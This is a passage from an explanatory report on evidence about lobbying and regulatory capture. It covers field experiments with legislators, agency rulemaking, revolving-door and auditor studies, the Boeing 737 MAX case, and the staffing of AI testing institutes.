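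The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* offers another way to reconcile the two American studies. Gilens and Page looked at the positions of the largest interest groups and industries, while Baumgartner's team looked at organisations of all sizes. The 100 businesses that spend most on lobbying account for between 37 and 48 percent of all business lobbying spending, and by 2012 about nine in ten stayed in the top 100 from one year to the next. They can afford to lobby everywhere and constantly, including on matters too small to attract an opponent. But the Sunlight Foundation goes too far in saying that these groups generally get their way, since Gilens and Page's model leaves more than 90 percent of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

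Neither American dataset is a good test of whether influence is greatest on quiet issues. Pollsters ask about policies that people have heard of, so the 1,779 questions leave out most obscure provisions. The 98 issues include obscure ones, but few of them had only one side. Some quiet requests also succeed because they are harmless. The Army needed helicopters, for example, and Congress might have paid for them without any lobbying. Companies also choose where to lobby and may help keep an issue quiet, so a record of quiet successes doesn't separate the effect of lobbying from the companies' reasons for choosing those issues. A few political scientists have avoided that problem by randomly choosing which legislators a lobbyist approaches.

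## Field experiments with legislators

In a field experiment on lobbying, researchers randomly choose which legislators receive a visit, an email or a report, and compare them with the rest. Without random choice, this comparison can mislead, because lobbyists pick their targets for a reason. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators already support an AI bill, and a lobbyist visits 20 members, 16 of whom are supporters. Even if she changes nobody's mind, 80 percent of the members she visited will support the bill, compared with 30 percent of the others. If she instead visits 20 opponents and wins over five, support will be 25 percent among those she visited and 50 percent among the others, so her visits will appear to have reduced support. If a lottery picks the 20, the two groups should differ only by chance before the visits, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to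 produce.

Experimenters need a lobbyist or a legislature willing to randomize part of its work, so most experiments involve modest requests on uncontroversial subjects. The experiments also measure different outcomes. Some measure attention, such as whether a legislator clicks on a link, and others measure access, such as whether she agrees to a meeting. Others measure whether she takes a position by cosponsoring a bill, which means adding her name to it as a public supporter. None of these outcomes is a vote, and a bill with plenty of support can still fail.

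### Donors and access

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors find it easier to get a meeting with a congressional office. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation that wanted members of the US House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby and had all donated to political campaigns. The emails described them as local campaign donors to 64 randomly chosen offices and as local constituents to the other 127.

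The offices agreed to some kind of meeting at similar rates, 48 percent for donors and 43 percent for constituents, but donors more often met senior people. They met the member of Congress or the chief of staff, the most senior aide, in 12.5 percent of offices, compared with 2.4 percent for constituents. With the next rank of aides included, the figures were 18.8 percent (12 of 64 offices) and 5.5 percent (7 of 127). These counts are small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The evidence for meetings with members of Congress themselves is weaker, because donors got them in only five offices and constituents in three.

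The emails did not say that the donors had given to the legislator being contacted. Kalla and Broockman suggest that an office might hope for a first donation or want to stop a donor from funding an opponent. Older studies often compared how donors fared with legislators they had funded and legislators they had not. If both kinds of legislator welcome a donor, that comparison understates the effect of donating. But offices may also have assumed that donors knew more or cared more about the bill, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

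In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no evidence of an advantage for donors when they sent freedom-of-information requests to municipal governments in five states. The two results may be compatible, because officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, while a chief of staff can choose whom to meet.

### Briefings from a neutral source

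In 2015, Adam Zelizer gained access to the legislature of an unnamed southern state by volunteering as an intern for its Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. He prepared briefings on 16 bills, randomly assigned four to each of about 75 legislators, and presented them in person, using a short research report.

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) found that a briefing made a legislator 60 percent more likely to cosponsor a bill. Few legislators cosponsored any given bill without a briefing, so the increase was only about five percentage points, or one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed. One bill had a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard Zelizer's critical briefing on it were less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it. This suggests that they were responding to the content and not just to a reminder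 that the bill existed. The briefings also widened disagreement, because they convinced legislators already inclined to support a bill and had little effect on the rest.

Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 and looked at whether the information spread. Legislators in that state shared offices in pairs, and their assistants sat in the same room. He estimates in the Niskanen Center's podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that the effect on an office mate was about 60 percent as large as the effect on the legislator he had briefed. He expects less of this on contested subjects, where legislators already have better information. AI bills that divide the parties or the industry would be a harder test than bills to help veterans.

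Survey experiments cover more subjects, but they record only what officials say they think. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. Officials moved towards the evidence both when the findings were more welcome to Republicans and when they were more welcome to Democrats. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reproduced his results almost perfectly.

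The quality of the evidence matters too. *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, an article by Daniel Bergan and his co-authors in Good Authority, describes an experiment in which 232 elected local officials read strong or weak evidence about policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence, which came from several studies with large samples, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. A single small study or a news anecdote barely changed support. Advocates of AI rules can seldom offer strong evidence because most of the rules are too new to have produced any.

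### The same facts from a lobbyist

Legislators seem to respond less when the information comes from a lobbyist. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, report four experiments from 2016 to 2018, one of them in the southern legislature Zelizer studied. There, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, on four bills each. A caucus staffer gave the same information to 25 of the 29 legislators assigned to him. Legislators cosponsored 16.3 percent of the bills on which they were due no briefing, 13.5 percent of those on which the campaigner was due to brief them, and 26.7 percent of those on which the staffer was.

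Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may have more credibility than outside advocates, but their figures give this only modest support. By chance, the staffer's list contained more of the bills that were popular anyway. When the researchers adjusted for this, his effect fell from ten percentage points to four, with a standard error of 3.1, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The previous year's experiment, which used the same staffer in the same building, is better evidence that staff briefings work.

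The other three experiments took place in a northern state with a full-time legislature. In 2016 and 2017, a college's lobbyist emailed about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support for two items in the education budget. He sent each legislator a one-page research report on only one of the items, chosen at random. The report did not make them more likely to tweet. In 2016, 1.4 percent of legislators tweeted about an item when they had received the report on it and 2.9 percent when they had not, and in 2017 the figures were 2.4 and 3.4 percent. Since every legislator received the request, these two experiments tested the effect of the report, not of being contacted. In 2018, the president of a trade association emailed about half of 196 legislators and did not contact the rest, and nobody in either group tweeted.

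In the three experiments where anyone responded, the margins of error allow a gain of at most one to three percentage points. That rules out large effects from this kind of lobbying, but not the very small ones that Kang estimates can be enough to make lobbying profitable.

### Lobbying over dinner

Lobbyists also meet legislators in restaurants, where they may be more persuasive. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues had a lobbying firm randomly assign every California legislator to one of three groups. The firm invited one group to meet at a local restaurant, invited another to meet at the Capitol, and did not contact the third. In both settings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy on social media.

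*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own summary for Good Authority, reports that legislators lobbied in restaurants supported the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those in either other group. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40 members and the gap is roughly ten people. Camp and colleagues put the effect of the same experiment at 12 points, about what you get by averaging the restaurant and office groups.

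The researchers think a relaxed setting makes people more receptive, and that giving up time outside the office signals that the request matters. Legislators whose earlier positions were close to the interest group's responded most, as Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying subsidizes allies would predict. Meeting in the legislator's office made no visible difference, which is consistent with Camp and colleagues' finding on emailed reports. The California result comes from one request in one state, so it needs repeating.

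If the finding holds up, it matters for transparency rules. The researchers also surveyed lobbyists in ten states, and 90 percent of the 316 who replied said they had lobbied legislators in at least one social setting. Records of campaign contributions do not show these meetings, so a law that required AI companies to report only their political donations would miss them.

### What offices know about their voters

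Ideally, a legislator knows what her voters want, even if she decides against it. To test how well real offices know this, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior congressional aides in August 2016. The aides estimated what share of people in their district or state would agree with each of five policies. The researchers compared these guesses with local estimates derived from large national surveys.

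About 80 percent of the aides said that constituents' opinions were extremely or very important to their advice. Yet 91 percent underestimated local support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Long experience in Congress did not make aides more accurate, and a close election mostly didn't either. Even Republican aides who expected their boss to win by just two points were wrong about support for background checks by an estimated 43 points.

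Only 9.6 percent of the invited aides took part, but those who did resembled congressional staff in general, except that more of them were Democrats. Their errors tended to follow their own opinions and were larger among aides who relied more on business and conservative groups. This does not prove that the groups misled them, since aides may seek out groups they already agree with.

The survey therefore included an experiment in which aides imagined receiving letters about a bill, and the researchers randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent of aides thought the letters at least somewhat representative of their constituents' opinions. The figure was 34 percent for ordinary constituents and 29 percent for members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each condition had only 17 to 36 aides, but the gaps were too large to attribute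 easily to chance. An AI company with many employees in a district could use the same tactic.

A second experiment examined whether campaign donors influence aides' views. Half the aides saw four statements about people who had given them a new perspective on a policy, and half saw the same four plus one about a group that had contributed to their boss's campaign. Each aide reported only how many statements were true, so nobody had to admit to being influenced by a donor. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45 percent agreed with the extra statement, but the standard error was 27 percentage points, so the true share could be almost anything. Even if a donor did give an aide a new perspective, the donation may not have been the reason.

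Correcting an office's mistakes about its voters can change how a legislator votes. Before a special session of the New Mexico legislature in the summer of 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. A later reanalysis by Coppock suggested that the total effect was nearly twice as large after accounting for legislators passing the results on to colleagues, but he reported that a coding error had affected his figures (Coppock 2016, *Information Spillovers*).

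The New Mexico poll covered specific proposals about to come up for a vote and gave each legislator information about her own district. Polls showing that Americans in general want AI regulated don't provide this kind of detail about bills or districts. The experiment suggests that advocates would do better to commission district polls on a particular bill shortly before the vote, but it also implies that they would lose votes wherever the bill was unpopular.

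### Emails about AI

The largest of these experiments was about AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email every state legislator in the country, reaching more than 7,300 offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Others gave expert information and linked to a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The researchers also varied whether an email emphasised economic and international competition or the social and ethical effects of AI. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

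Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff considered the difference small enough to call the two equally effective. Ethical and economic framing also did equally well, among legislators of both parties. This result is more encouraging for advocates of AI ethics than Schiff's later study of tweets, which found that public discussion of ethics had no clear effect on Congress.

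In a summary for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff define engagement as clicking on a link to the story or fact sheet, clicking to register for the webinar, or attending it. The percentages are relative to the control group. If 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, a 34 percent rise would mean 134. An aide may have clicked rather than the legislator, and engaging didn't require agreeing with the material. The control email contained almost nothing about AI, so the experiment shows that offices prefer material on the subject to a description of the sender. It can't show whether either kind of material changed a legislator's opinion.

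The emails went out about a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had dealt with AI. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which suggests that novelty was part of the appeal. Legislative offices now hear about AI from companies, unions, parents and rival campaigns, so the same emails would probably get a smaller response today. The finding that stories do as well as facts may last longer, but the 2021 experiment did not test the think tank's story against an opposing one, which it would face in a debate over an actual bill.

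Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more than the others. This is a problem for using briefings to help poorly equipped legislatures catch up, because the offices with the least access to expertise were less likely to accept it when it was free.

### From support to law

Even a large effect on individual legislators may not change a law. One bill in Zelizer's briefings would have exempted military officer training classes from the limit on state scholarships, because students who took these extra classes could run out of funding before they graduated. Legislators like to be seen supporting such measures, but the bill failed because it might have cost around half a million dollars a year. In the CREDO experiment, only nine of the 191 legislators cosponsored the bill to ban a chemical, and the House never voted on it. The proportion who cosponsored was the same whether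 or not their offices had heard about donors, and some of the nine had never answered the request for a meeting. With so few cosponsors, Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether better access had any effect on support.

Randomly assigning legislators is also a poor way to measure effects on laws. A legislature either passes a bill or doesn't, so there is one outcome however many members the researchers brief. Zelizer had 16 bills and briefed about 19 legislators on each. He could compare legislators who had heard about a bill with those who had not, but he had no bills without briefings to use as a comparison. To measure an effect on laws, researchers would have to choose at random which of many bills to promote, or which of many governments to approach.

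The legislators who respond most may not be the ones a bill needs. Zelizer's briefings worked on members already inclined to agree, and the California dinners worked best on the interest group's natural allies. Winning more such supporters helps if they work harder for the bill, but it doesn't secure the vote of the pivotal legislator, who may be a sceptic.

Camp and colleagues note that their lobbyists arrived late, when the text of most bills was largely settled, and that lobbying may have more effect on drafting, committee amendments and the few people who control a bill's progress. Their northern experiments could not test this because they excluded party leaders and, in 2018, the heads of key committees. The college's lobbyist needed to be sure of reaching the leaders, so he could not choose whether to contact them by lottery. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about how a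 lobbyist might influence the legislators who decide which bills get a vote.

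## Studies of regulatory agencies, inspectors and auditors

US agencies write far more binding rules than Congress does. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) cites a count of 3,410 notice-and-comment rules in 2015, about 30 for every law Congress passed that year. A statute on advanced AI would probably leave an agency to decide which models count as dangerous, which tests developers must run and what happens when a model fails one. Experiments on legislators can't show who influences those decisions. To study that influence, other researchers have compared draft rules with final ones, followed officials into their next jobs and, in India, changed who pays the inspector.

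### What a finding of capture requires

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to establish three things:

1. what the public interest required, in terms definite enough for evidence to contradict them;
2. that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, and did so effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

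Many well-known accusations fail on the third point. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He expected the commission that enforced the act to come to share the railways' view, and thought the railways should make use of it. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only one interested observer's prediction.

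Almost any rule makes somebody better off, as the economist Roger Noll observed, so a rule that suits an industry doesn't prove capture. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He inferred that they now valued the limit as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also go unchallenged because the public supports it, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

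According to The New Rambler, Carpenter and Moss concede that probably no case meets their standard without controversy. Their closest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which for decades decided which airlines could fly which American routes, but even there they find it hard to prove that the industry acted to bring about capture. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, because companies' efforts are often hard to document, but they think false accusations are the more common mistake. An agency that doesn't meet the standard for capture may still be under a good deal of industry influence.

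Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose an AI safety rule would have produced $10 billion in net benefits as designed. If industry influence reduces that to $4 billion, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off than with no rule. If the influence turns the benefit into a net loss of $1 billion, the capture is strong. Stigler and many who followed him treated evidence of capture as a case for deregulation, but capture supports deregulation only if it is strong. Even then, if companies have made a necessary rule too weak, the remedy may be to replace it rather than repeal it.

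Moss and Carpenter conclude from their collection of case studies that most, and perhaps all, regulation is weakly captured. They suspect strong capture is much less common, though case studies of a few agencies can't establish how common it is.

### Comments on draft rules

The easiest place to look for industry influence is the public record of comments on draft rules. An early study by Marissa Golden, from 1998, examined 11 rules from three agencies. Businesses commented heavily, but she found little sign that agencies favoured them, and the final rules seldom differed much from the drafts.

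Studies with larger samples had different results. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. Only business comments influenced the content of the final rules, and businesses had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments. In a separate study of 40 rules, Susan Yackee found that final rules tended to move toward less or more regulation, depending on which the commenters mostly asked for.

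These studies found that businesses influenced agencies, but this does not establish capture, since an agency may follow a business's advice because the advice is right. Susan Yackee also studied 36 Department of Transportation rules and found that businesses influenced some of them without dominating the process. She suggested that state and local governments had helped prevent capture by giving the agencies another source of information.

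Many of the changes commenters obtain are small. In *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Agencies agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer wording, but to a significantly smaller share of the requests for substantive changes.

Agencies also discuss many comments that they then reject. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and compared the agencies' citations of comments with changes in the binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises his results and reports that about two-thirds of the citations came with no change to that text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. According to Love, agencies do this to prepare for court, where judges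 may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overstate the company's influence.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, broke rules down into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. They used language models, checked against human readers, to match comments to obligations in 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings. Agency staff revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the rest. But most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

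Part of that gap may come from differences between rules. A controversial rule attracts many comments and may also need a lot of rewriting, whatever the comments say. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the link became weaker and they could no longer distinguish it from chance. Their estimate was consistent with anything from a slight negative association to a large positive one, so it does not show that comments have no effect. Whether commenters opposed or supported an obligation made no clear difference. The EPA revised 62.3 percent of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those with at least one supporter, which suggests that it was not simply counting votes.

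Commenters with allies in Congress may do better. *Policy Influence*, a chapter by Devin Judge-Lord, reports that coalitions won more often when they brought in more members of Congress, and that members disproportionately sided with private interests such as business-led coalitions. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) examines comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to others, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. Both results can be true, because Kinnard measured whether the SEC cited a comment, and Love's work shows how often agencies cite comments without changing the rule.

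### Before the draft and after the comments

An agency has usually settled the main features of a rule by the time it publishes a draft. Courts are also suspicious of a final rule that goes beyond the scope of the draft, so a requirement that a company has kept out of the draft is hard to add later. Once the draft is public, many federal departments restrict officials' private conversations with outsiders about the rule or require officials to record them, but no similar restrictions apply while officials are writing the draft.

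In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011), Yackee tried to measure the effect of these early conversations. She chose 19 rules that seven transport agencies had begun with a notice asking the public for ideas, so she could compare what the agency first had in mind with what it later proposed or abandoned. Her team telephoned people who had responded to the notices, and 133 agreed to take part. Of the 126 who answered a question about whether they had also communicated privately with officials about the rule, 49 said they had.

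Commenters who had private contact had an estimated 82 percent chance of seeing the rule move in the direction they wanted, compared with 58 percent for those who had none. Private contact also seemed to help people block rules they disliked, although that comparison included only seven withdrawn rules. Most of those who got the shift they wanted had asked for less regulation.

The comparison does not rule out other explanations. People who had private contact were also more likely to give officials data, scientific studies or suggested wording, so useful information may account for some of their success. In addition, Yackee measured the direction in which a whole rule moved. If an agency dropped a requirement, everyone who wanted less regulation counted as successful, even if only one of them, or none, had changed officials' minds.

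Unequal access at this stage is easier to show than its effects. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms submitted most of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. Groups representing the people the rules protected sent only a few general comments. An AI agency that talked mainly to developers while drafting a rule would have the same gap in its information, and the comment period might come too late to fill it.

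Lobbyists can also try to influence significant rules after the comment period, when the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews them. Simon Haeder and Yackee found that the office suggested changes to about three-quarters of the drafts it reviewed. For final rules from 2005 to 2011 that drew lobbying during the review, the text changed by 18 percent on average, and it changed more when business groups outnumbered others. Controversial rules attract both lobbyists and revisions, so some of this association would exist even if the lobbying had no effect. Independent commissions were exempt from the review until 2025, when President Trump ordered them to take part. Under that order, making an AI regulator independent would not exempt its rules from White House review.

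### Evidence in comments about AI

Information capture is influence gained by controlling or flooding the information officials rely on. It is a particular worry for AI because developers know more about their models than any agency does. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. Each docket was a draft rule or a request for information that the agency later followed with something like guidance or a report. They removed very short comments and mass mailings from an initial 13,698, leaving 2,664, and then used language models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited.

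Business comments cited fewer sources than those of any other kind of organisation, and only individuals cited fewer. Tran and colleagues' model implies that a comment of typical length would have about four citations if it came from a business, about nine if it came from a civil society group and nearly ten if it came from a university. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

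The study is evidence against information capture through comments alone, since one would expect the opposite pattern if companies were using comments to flood agencies with technical material. Trade associations narrow the gap a little. They cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual firms, and over three times as many legal sources, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations.

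Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of organisation in how much they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more than others, as an earlier study had found in the food industry. About 56 percent of the organisations in their data cited themselves at least once, but 38 organisations, including civil society groups and universities as well as businesses, made more than half of all such citations. Of the research that businesses cited from their own work, 64 percent had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

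Citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer's most useful knowledge, such as internal test results or the cost of a safety measure, may appear in a comment without a source, though officials will find it harder to check than a published article. Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out total volume, and businesses sent more comments than any other group. The study did not measure whether the evidence had any effect, since many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule.

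The other routes to information capture remain untested. Companies can brief officials privately before a draft exists, and they can pay for research that others cite. If a company funds a university study and the university then cites it, the citation counts as the university's. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups cite many kinds of source. But the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported, and a campaign group can cite widely while choosing only evidence that helps its case.

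### Patent examiners and their next employers

Studies of the revolving door examine whether officials are lenient with companies that might hire them. Most can't link a particular decision to a particular future employer. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018) does so for the US Patent and Trademark Office by combining more than a million patent applications with records of where examiners later worked. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications, where they earn much more.

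Two features of the office make it a good place to test for favouritism. Supervisors must review junior examiners' decisions but mostly approve them automatically, so examiners have a lot of discretion. The office also assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners can't choose easy applications from a favoured firm.

Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would otherwise grant 60 of every 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 from such a firm. The difference also appears when comparing decisions by the same examiner, so it doesn't simply reflect lenient examiners being more likely to join law firms.

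Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several tests that count against the explanation that examiners favoured their future employers because they already admired the firms' work, and that the firms hired them because they got on well. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, as one would expect if they wanted to work in that area but didn't know which firms would have vacancies. Those who later left for law firms favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

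Later patents cited the favoured patents 21 to 27 percent less often than others, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions. This is better evidence of harm than most studies of the revolving door offer, because it covers the quality of the decisions as well as whom they favoured.

Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patent examiners still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. It measures the public interest and shows a shift away from it, but does not show that the firms set out to cause the shift. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that, without any agreement, examiners may respond to an unspoken understanding or avoid annoying a possible employer. Intent is so hard to prove partly because capture doesn't require a recorded agreement, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, where a firm rewards an official for keeping quiet.

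Tabakovic and Wollmann also decline to recommend a ban on moving to industry. A ban might deter talented people from joining the office, and examiners may work harder in the hope of a better job. They can't tell from their data whether these benefits of allowing moves outweigh the harm from biased decisions. An AI agency that forbade its staff to work for developers would face the same problem, probably in a worse form, because few employers outside the industry need the same skills.

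### Leniency without the revolving door

Officials can be lenient for reasons unrelated to their careers. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared how state and federal examiners supervised the same American banks. The two take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so the comparison isn't skewed by stricter supervisors being sent to weaker banks.

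Federal examiners downgraded banks' safety ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. More banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, so the federal examiners' greater strictness seems at least partly warranted.

Agarwal and his colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State supervisors appeared to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this leniency is a shift towards what the banks wanted, without evidence that the banks caused it. Banning examiners from taking industry jobs would not fix it, though a bigger budget might help. A state that depends on an AI company for jobs and taxes might also be lenient with it,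 even if the company never asked for leniency.

The prospect of a job in industry can even make an official stricter. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. They compared two explanations of how a lawyer who wants a job at a private firm might behave: she might go easy on the firm's clients, or she might fight hard to show how good she is. On the whole, lawyers who later left for private firms that defend such cases had been tougher, although some subgroups showed signs of leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that this finding concerns lawyers' general toughness, not how they treated the particular companies their future employers defended.

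Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more bank regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense. This is hard to explain if banks mainly hired regulators to reward leniency, but makes sense if strict enforcement leads banks to look for people who understand the rules. That demand would also give regulators a reason to favour complicated rules, which make their expertise more valuable.

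These studies may conflict because employers can observe and value different things in each case. A law firm sees the examiner's name on every patent decision and gains directly if its applications succeed. But it learns more about an SEC lawyer's skill when she wins cases. An official who tests AI models and publishes difficult technical work may therefore advance her career by finding flaws. One who decides privately whether a single company may release its model is in a position more like the patent examiner's, especially if that company is among the few likely to hire her.

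### Who pays the auditor

Many safety rules depend on outside auditors, but companies often choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports a violation risks losing a client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

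Gujarat already required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. An experiment there covered 473 plants in two cities and placed about half of them, chosen by lottery, under new rules for two years. In this group, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors also received extra pay for accurate reports.

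Under the old arrangement, the audits were almost useless. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit on particulates (fine particles such as soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors tended to record readings just below the limit, whatever the real figure was. Under the new rules, they were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

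The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Presumably their managers expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. The trial is stronger evidence than most research on regulation, because most studies can only compare officials or companies that also differ in other ways.

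The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. The regulator also knew what to measure. An auditor can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no equally settled way to measure whether an AI model is dangerous. Paying auditors centrally would remove one reason for them to flatter a developer, but they would still need to work out which tests to run.

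In a second experiment in Gujarat, the same researchers had the regulator inspect a randomly chosen group of plants about twice as often as others, but pollution in that group barely fell. Officials had already been using their limited inspections on the plants they suspected of the worst violations, so most of the extra visits went to plants where there was less to find. Discretion creates room for favouritism, as the patent study shows, but here officials used it to direct inspections where they did the most good.

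### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to certify parts of their employer's designs on its behalf, which goes further than letting companies hire their auditors. The agency has delegated work in some form for decades because it can't employ enough engineers to check every component of every aircraft.

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor had triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know this.

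By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500. A congressional investigation reported that in a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. These employees had a conflict of interest much like that of the auditors in Gujarat, except that they depended on the company for their whole salary.

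Some of the evidence for capture is unusually strong. Safety was the FAA's legal duty, so the public interest is clear. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and the deception led to weaker training requirements than the agency might otherwise have set. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Deceiving a regulator in one case does not alone meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires repeatedly steering the regulator away from its purpose.

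Congress had encouraged delegation for years, with the industry's support, and expanded it in a law passed weeks before the first crash. American airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system. The case shows how an agency can lose the ability to notice that something has changed, because the people who understand the change work for the company. Investigators chose it because it ended in disaster, so it can't be used to estimate how often delegation goes wrong. In its 2020 response, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over who acts on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

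### The bodies that test AI models

Governments that want to test advanced AI models have the same staffing problem as the FAA, and less time to solve it. People who can test these models can usually earn much more at the companies that build them.

Britain did the most to build its own expertise. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and was advertising salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for a leading AI company. The American equivalent started with about $10 million from Congress. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The European Commission's AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, but they also funded research and promoted the use of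 AI. These figures may have changed since.

The British and American bodies had skilled staff but gained early access to models through voluntary agreements. A company that disliked their findings could offer less access next time, which gave testers a reason to stay on good terms with it even if none of them wanted a job there. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information and access to general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine their developers. To use these powers well, it needs people who can tell when a developer's answer is incomplete. The FAA had full legal authority to examine MCAS, but too few of its engineers knew enough about the software to ask the right questions.

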